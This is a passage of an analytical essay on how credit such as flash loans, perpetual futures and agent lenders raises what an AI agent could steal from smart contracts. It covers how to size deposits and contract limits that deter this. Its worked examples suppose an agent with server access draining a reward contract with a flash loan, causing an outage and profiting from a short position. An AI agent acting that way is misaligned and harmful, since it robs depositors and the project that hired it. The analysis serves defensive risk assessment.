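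Rival bots can still take the profit from an attack on a live blockchain. A private copy of a blockchain has no rival bots, so Mythos Preview could keep its simulated profit from Makina. In the real attack, a bot seems to have taken the profit before the attacker could.

The tests also understate profits because they count only the tokens an agent gains on the copied blockchain. They miss any profit from a short position elsewhere, whether the agent steals from a project or damages it.

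### Repeating the tests with less capital

To measure how much credit adds, researchers could run the same model on the same contracts with $1,000 and no access to lenders, with $1,000 and access to flash loans, and with the existing large grant. The table gives invented results for three flaws, with the grant available across several transactions.

| Flaw | $1,000, no credit | $1,000 and flash loans | Large grant |
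|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can withdraw other people's fees | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| An $80 million trade can distort a price | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A $5 million overnight deposit earns too large a reward | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,250,000 |

In this example, the agent can take $1 million more with flash loans than without them, and the grant overstates what it could take with flash loans by $200,000. Another version could allow ordinary loans against collateral, which last longer than flash loans but require the agent to own assets first.

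The flash-loan version wouldn't need an invented credit limit, because a copy of a blockchain already contains the flash lenders, with the balances they had at the time. But the agent would have to write the code to borrow from them, and it might fail at that even if it understood the flaw. Researchers could separate failures to borrow from failures to understand the flaw by giving the agent a ready-made borrowing tool with the real limits and fees.

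Researchers could also study attacks that agents have already produced. If an agent started with $300 million and its balance never fell below $220 million during the attack, it used at most $80 million. They could compare that sum with what flash lenders held at the time. The sum would sometimes overstate the capital required, because an agent with free money has no reason to economise. Even the first bZx attacker, who had to repay a loan, used more than the most profitable amount.

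No one appears to have published either comparison, but a study by Kou and Shen suggests where credit would matter most. They classified 901 attacks from DeFiHackLabs, the collection behind SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench. Of the 149 they identified as price manipulation, 84.6% used flash loans or similar borrowing from a trading pool, so many of these would probably fail or earn much less without credit. Of all 901 attacks, 38.1% did not involve a trading pool. Many of those relied on bookkeeping mistakes or missing access checks, and an agent may need little more than the transaction fee to carry them out.

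## How the channels compare, and how credit changes the largest gain

A channel adds net spending power if the agent can spend more with the loan than it could have by using or selling the collateral.

| Channel | What replaces an identity check | Largest amount | How long it lasts | What it can pay for | Who loses if the agent defaults | Adds net spending power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave loan | Collateral | About 80% of the value of ether, within the pool's caps and cash | No due date | Anything | The agent, then depositors if the collateral falls short | No |
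| Flash loan | Repayment in the same transaction | Whatever flash lenders hold | One transaction | Anything on that blockchain | Nobody, because the loan never takes effect | Yes, until the transaction ends |
| Hyperliquid perpetual future | Margin | 40 times the margin for bitcoin, less for small tokens | Until the trader or exchange closes it | Only the position | The agent, then the HLP vault or winning traders | No |
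| Deferred x402 payment | An account with a payment method, or nothing | Each seller's limit | Often a day | The seller's service | The seller, or the network that bills the agent | Yes, in services |
| Floe secured loan | Collateral | 95% of a cash deposit, 70% of ether or bitcoin | One day to a year | Anything | The agent | No |
| ClawCredit | Monitoring and a repayment record | $10 in its examples | No published term | Purchases it approves | ClawCredit | Yes |
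| Clawloan | A repayment record | $10 to $50 at first, $1,000 or more later | Up to seven days | Anything | The lender | Yes |
| Operator's credit card | A check on the operator | The card's limit | About seven weeks | What merchants sell | The operator, then the bank | Yes |
| Aave credit delegation | The operator's collateral | The operator's allowance | No due date | Anything | The operator | Yes |

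No channel gives an anonymous agent without assets a large sum to use as it likes for weeks. Flash loans must be repaid too soon, perpetual futures require margin, and Clawloan's cash loans start very small. An agent gets around these limits mainly through its operator, who may have an established identity, an income or collateral that the agent lacks.

The lenders also have different incentives to monitor how an agent spends the money. ClawCredit loses money if an agent buys something and never repays, so it approves each purchase. A flash lender is repaid whether the borrower uses the loan for arbitrage or to drain someone else's contract. The largest loans therefore get the least scrutiny, and the people they put at risk are not party to them.

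The "No" entries for collateral assume that the collateral is worth its quoted price. When it is worth less, as with rsETH, borrowing can add a great deal of spending power.

### The most a contract can lose

Computer scientists have studied how much anyone could extract from a group of smart contracts. Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, gave an early formal definition. They consider every sequence of transactions that a player could place on the blockchain from its current state. The extractable value is

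EV = max (final balance − initial balance),

where each balance is the total ether in the player's accounts and the maximum covers all those sequences. Their player is usually a miner, who can also reorder other people's transactions. An ordinary agent would have to pay for that power, so its own gain may be lower.

In one of their examples, a player needs a minimum amount of capital to profit. A betting contract holds 100 ETH. A player stakes another 100 ETH and collects all 200 if a Uniswap pool comes to hold more ETH than units of another token. Suppose the pool holds 640 ETH and 1,000 tokens. Under the constant-product rule, selling slightly more than 160 ETH to the pool leaves it with just over 800 ETH and just under 800 tokens. The player collects the 200 ETH and reverses the trade. Ignoring fees, a player needs slightly more than 260 ETH to gain 100 ETH this way. A player with less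 gains nothing, and having more doesn't increase the gain.

Under the paper's condition, this pool would be safe against a player with up to 360 ETH, the difference between its two balances. That limit is too high, because a player who sells ether to the pool also takes tokens out of it. Babel and colleagues add that capital will rarely limit an attacker in practice, since flash loans can supply it. A flash loan of just over 260 ETH would let a player with no money win this bet.

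The total a player can extract doesn't show whose money is at risk. An attacker might be able to empty either an old contract or a new one, each holding one token, but not both. Adding the new contract then leaves the most the attacker can take at one token, although the new contract's users could lose everything. Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, use a case like this to argue for measuring the loss of chosen victims instead of the attacker's gain.

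If W is what the attacker's wallet contains, the largest loss is

L(W) = max (value the victims hold before − value they hold after),

over all the transactions the attacker can make. Token prices stay fixed throughout. If the victims hold V to begin with, then:

- 0 ≤ L(W) ≤ V. The attacker can always do nothing, and the victims can't lose more than they have.
- L(W) ≤ L(W′) if W′ contains at least as much of every token as W. Contracts in this model can't see what is in a caller's wallet, so a richer attacker can copy a poorer one and leave the extra money unspent.
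- Beyond some wallet W*, L(W) stops rising. Its final level, L∞, is the loss that an attacker with unlimited wealth could cause.

The third result holds because blockchains record tokens in whole units of some smallest size, so the loss can't keep rising in ever smaller steps. Without a smallest unit, the loss could keep rising toward a ceiling and never reach it.

L(W) can jump at a very low level of wealth. In one example, an attacker must pay a fee of one token before it can take 100 ETH, so L(W) rises from zero to the victims' entire 100 ETH once the attacker has that token. In another, the attacker needs a different token from the one it holds to exploit a mispriced pool, so it buys that token elsewhere. Estimates of an agent's capital should therefore count everything it could exchange, not just its balance in one currency.

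*A theoretical basis for MEV* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2023) had earlier defined the most that any attacker could gain, whatever its identity or current wealth. That attacker can hold at most the tokens that already exist on the blockchain, while L∞ has no such limit. Both definitions allow more than a flash loan does, because the attacker can keep the money from one transaction to the next.

### From the victims' loss to the agent's gain

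Let G(K) be the most an agent with usable capital K can take from contracts. If the victims include every contract it can take from, G(K) can't exceed L∞, because transactions move wealth without creating any. An agent with only its own money m can take at most G(m), and credit moves that limit towards L∞. In the betting example, an extra 11 ETH raises the largest gain by 100 ETH for a player with 250 ETH, but doesn't raise it for a player with 100 or 1,000 ETH.

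L∞ leaves out two other gains. The agent may keep an unsecured loan, which costs the lender rather than the contracts. It may also profit from a short position on another exchange. If B is the value of the credit it keeps, N the size of the short position, d the fractional fall in price and c the trading cost, then

largest gain = max [G(K) + B + Nd − c].

The maximum covers the ways the agent could divide its money. A dollar posted as margin can't fund another attack at the same time. A flash loan can increase K, but it can't serve as margin for a short position that has to stay open until the price falls.

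Suppose an agent with $10,000 of ether maintains servers for a small crypto project and decides when one of its contracts pays out rewards. The contract holds $300,000 in rewards and $2 million in customers' deposits. When the agent triggers a payout, every depositor receives rewards in proportion to its deposit at that moment. The deposits are safe, but an agent that makes a large deposit just before the payout can take most of the rewards:

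G(K) = 300,000K/(2,000,000 + K).

Taking the rewards or causing an outage would also cut the price of the project's token by 15%. The agent can short that token at 5x leverage, but must do so before the price reacts. The table treats the agent and its operator as one party and ignores fees.

| Credit available | Largest gain | How |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,493 | The agent sells its ether and deposits $10,000 |
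| Loan against its ether | $1,493 | Aave would lend $8,000, less than the sale raises |
| Operator's card | $1,493 | The operator has to pay the bill |
| x402 purchases | $1,967 | The agent also owes 474 sellers $5 each and resells the services for a fifth of the price |
| $500 unsecured loan | $2,067 | The agent deposits $10,500 and never repays the loan |
| Perpetual future | $7,500 | The agent uses its $10,000 as margin for a $50,000 short position |
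| $38 million flash loan | About $285,000 | The agent owns 95% of the deposits at the moment of the payout |
| All of them | About $293,849 | $285,000 from the rewards, $7,875 from the short position and $974 in unpaid credit |

In the last row, the agent adds the $500 loan to its margin, so the short position grows to $52,500. The loan against ether adds nothing. If the agent kept its ether and posted the $8,000 from Aave as margin, it would make $6,000 on the short position instead of the $7,500 that requires selling the ether. Adding the two gains would count the same ether twice. Treating the flash loan as margin would be a much bigger mistake, since a $38 million margin would imply a $28.5 million profit on the short position.

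Flash loans account for 97% of the total, and the first few million dollars borrowed add the most. A $2 million loan would earn half the rewards, and an $8 million loan would earn 80%. Fees can make a smaller loan more profitable than a larger one. At Aave's 0.05% fee, the most profitable loan would be about $32.6 million, for a gain of roughly $266,000 after the fee.

The project's contract holds $2.3 million, but L∞ is only $300,000 because the agent can't touch the deposits. Someone who used the contract's whole balance as the estimate would demand nearly eight times as much as needed. L∞ is close to the right total in this example only by luck, because two errors partly cancel. It overstates the rewards the agent can take by $15,000 and misses $8,849 of gains elsewhere.

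### When the agent borrows its deposit

If the project is certain to catch the agent cheating, it needs a deposit of at least $293,849. An agent with $10,000 can't provide that, so its operator or a lender would have to. A borrowed deposit may do much less to deter cheating than its size suggests.

Take a smaller case, in which an agent posts a $10,000 deposit and has borrowed $9,000 of it without recourse. If it cheats, the customer receives the full $10,000. The lender loses $9,000 and the agent loses only $1,000. Even with certain detection, the deposit deters gains only up to $1,000. If the agent borrows a fraction b of the deposit, the earlier condition pD ≥ G becomes

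p(1 − b)D ≥ G.

To deter a $10,000 gain from an agent that borrows 90%, the customer would have to demand $100,000.

Interest on the loan doesn't restore the deterrent, because the agent has already paid it by the time it decides whether to cheat and gets none of it back by behaving well. Recourse to the operator does help. If the lender could recover half of its loss that way, cheating would cost the agent and operator $5,500 together. A loan against good collateral doesn't weaken the deterrent, because an agent that borrows an $8,000 deposit against $10,000 of ether and then forfeits the deposit still has to repay $8,000 to recover the ether.

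*STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on blockchains that rely on staked deposits, compares the "cost of corruption", the least an attacker loses in a successful attack, with the "profit from corruption", the most it can gain. If the stake is borrowed, deterrence depends on the part of that cost the attacker itself bears. An observer who sees only the size of the deposit may greatly overestimate that part.

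Economists call a similar difficulty the judgment-proof problem. Someone is judgment-proof if they have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, and so takes too many risks and too little care. The agent that borrows 90% of its deposit is in the same position, even though the customer will receive full compensation.

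This affects accidents as well as theft. Suppose a $200 check would reduce the chance of a $10,000 loss by five percentage points. The check is worth $500 to the customer. An agent with $10,000 of its own at stake would also save $500 on average, so it would gain by paying for the check, but an agent with only $1,000 at stake would save just $50 and would do better to skip it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which discusses insurance for frontier AI, cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in environmental cases and some evidence that compulsory insurance can help. Premiums make the injurer pay for expected losses in advance. The insurance has to be compulsory because someone who can't be made to pay for a loss has little reason to insure against it.

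A lender that finances a deposit without recourse is in a position similar to an insurer's. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that insurance's effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. Someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm would pay at most $100 to reduce the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of insurance and a premium that reflects precautions, the same reduction would save that person $500. If the insurer can't observe precautions, insurance makes people less careful. A lender that watches an agent closely and sets the interest rate accordingly might make a borrowed deposit more useful, but it would need better evidence than data the agent supplies.

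The order in which creditors get paid matters too. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) models an entrepreneur who uses secured debt to shield assets from accident victims in bankruptcy. The entrepreneur borrows more than is good for society. Putting victims ahead of secured lenders prevents the excessive borrowing but weakens the incentive to take precautions. A deposit in a smart contract automatically puts the customer ahead of other creditors, which protects the customer's compensation but does not give the agent any more of its own money to lose.

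A customer that wants deterrence should therefore ask who financed the deposit and whether the operator must repay the loan. Public transactions may show where the money came from, but they won't reveal a private agreement to forgive the debt. A guarantee from an operator with enough assets to honor it would be better evidence.

### Where it makes sense to assume unlimited capital

A simple rule would be to ignore the agent's balance and assume it can raise any sum. This works well for the reward contract, because the attack needs only one transaction, the flash lenders have the money, and the agent's job gives it a power that strangers lack. Doubling the agent's own wealth would hardly change what it could take. The agent might lack the skill to carry out the attack, but models are improving too quickly for a customer to rely on that.

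If deposits had to stay in the contract for a day before they earned rewards, flash loans would no longer help. An agent with only its own $10,000 could then take at most $1,493, so a deposit of $300,000 would be about 200 times too large for that risk. But the customer should consider the operator's wealth as well as the agent's own funds, because an operator with $5 million could deposit it for a day and take about $214,000.

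The supply of flash loans also differs among blockchains. If lenders on a small network held only $500,000, a borrower could use a flash loan to take $60,000 of the rewards. The customer could demand a smaller deposit there, but would have to keep checking the supply, since lenders can add money at any time.

Another mistake is to treat everything within a system as available to steal. *STAKESURE* mentions a website that gave Ethereum a "security ratio" of 11 in June 2023, which is the value of assets on the network divided by the stake protecting it. A ratio above 1 doesn't show that an attack would be profitable, because controlling the network would not let an attacker take every asset on it. Similarly, an attacker could not take the $2 million of safe deposits in the reward contract.

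A deposit also doesn't help if a stranger could carry out the same theft, because the agent could trigger the payout from a new address without losing its deposit. The project would have to fix the contract instead. Charging the agent for a risk that everyone poses would only make honest work more expensive.

Needlessly large deposits are expensive. At 5%, tying up $300,000 costs $15,000 a year, which could easily exceed the pay for maintaining a few servers. Shavell finds that the best minimum-asset requirement is below the full harm, because a higher one excludes people whose activity is worthwhile. In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm. A third of people would gain $15 from it and the rest $5, so only those who gain $15 should take part. Requiring about $50 in assets is enough to discourage the others, because they would expect to pay at least $5 in damages,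 which cancels their gain. Requiring $100 would also exclude people with $50 to $100 who would gain $15.

This result doesn't fully apply to deliberate theft. If a theft is worth $10,000 and detection is certain, a $9,000 deposit still leaves the thief $1,000 ahead. A deposit below the full harm can make sense when the harm is larger than the gain, as in the first bZx attack.

An estimate that assumes unlimited capital can still be too low if it counts only what the contracts could lose on the day someone sets the deposit. Babel and colleagues point out that their measure covers a single state of the blockchain. In their example, a miner can make 1 ETH immediately or 10 ETH by waiting for a contract to change. Similarly, if rewards start at $300,000 and grow by $100,000 a month, an agent that waits three months can aim for $600,000.

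Bartoletti and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure does not count attacks that freeze tokens without removing them. An agent that refused to trigger payouts would cause no loss by their definition. If the refusal lowered the price of the project's token, the agent could profit from a short position. Their model also excludes this profit because it holds prices fixed.

### Reducing the gain instead of raising the deposit

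The project could change how its contract works and require a much smaller deposit. The daily limit in the table is based on the assumption that staff would notice a theft within a day.

| Change | Gain from rewards | Gain from the short position | Unpaid credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $285,000 | $7,875 | $974 | $293,849 |
| The unsecured lender pays sellers directly | $285,000 | $7,500 | $574 | $293,074 |
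| The contract pays at most $10,000 a day | $9,500 | $7,875 | $974 | $18,349 |
| Deposits must wait a day to earn rewards | $0 | $7,875 | $974 | $8,849 |

Restricting the unsecured loan does almost nothing for the project. The agent could no longer keep $500 in cash, but it could buy $500 of services and resell them for $100. ClawCredit has good reason to impose such a restriction to protect itself, but it doesn't control flash loans. The project can restrict the keys it gives the agent, but the operator can still open a short position from another wallet.

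The daily limit works however the agent raises the money. Even with a billion borrowed dollars, it could take no more than $10,000 a day. The limit has to apply to the whole contract, not to each address. The limit would delay honest depositors, who would need at least a month to collect the existing $300,000. Paying rewards daily from the start would avoid this backlog.

With the waiting period, the agent's own money is worth more as margin than as a deposit, so the most profitable plan is to skip the rewards. The wait would not stop a wealthy operator, and it would inconvenience new depositors. Combining it with the daily limit would also work against a wealthy operator, but it would slow payments to everyone.

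For contracts that rely on market prices, a price feed that attackers can't influence can be as useful as a delay. Bartoletti and colleagues prove that for a simple lending pool with such a feed and a fixed interest formula, even an attacker with unlimited wealth can't cause a larger loss by interacting with other contracts. The proof assumes that the feed is accurate, which it wasn't for rsETH.

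Only the restriction on the unsecured loan affects the short position, and it lowers the gain by $375. To reduce that gain further, the project would have to make an outage less damaging, for example with a backup server that the agent doesn't control. If the backup limited the price drop to 3%, a $52,500 short position would earn $1,575 instead of $7,875.
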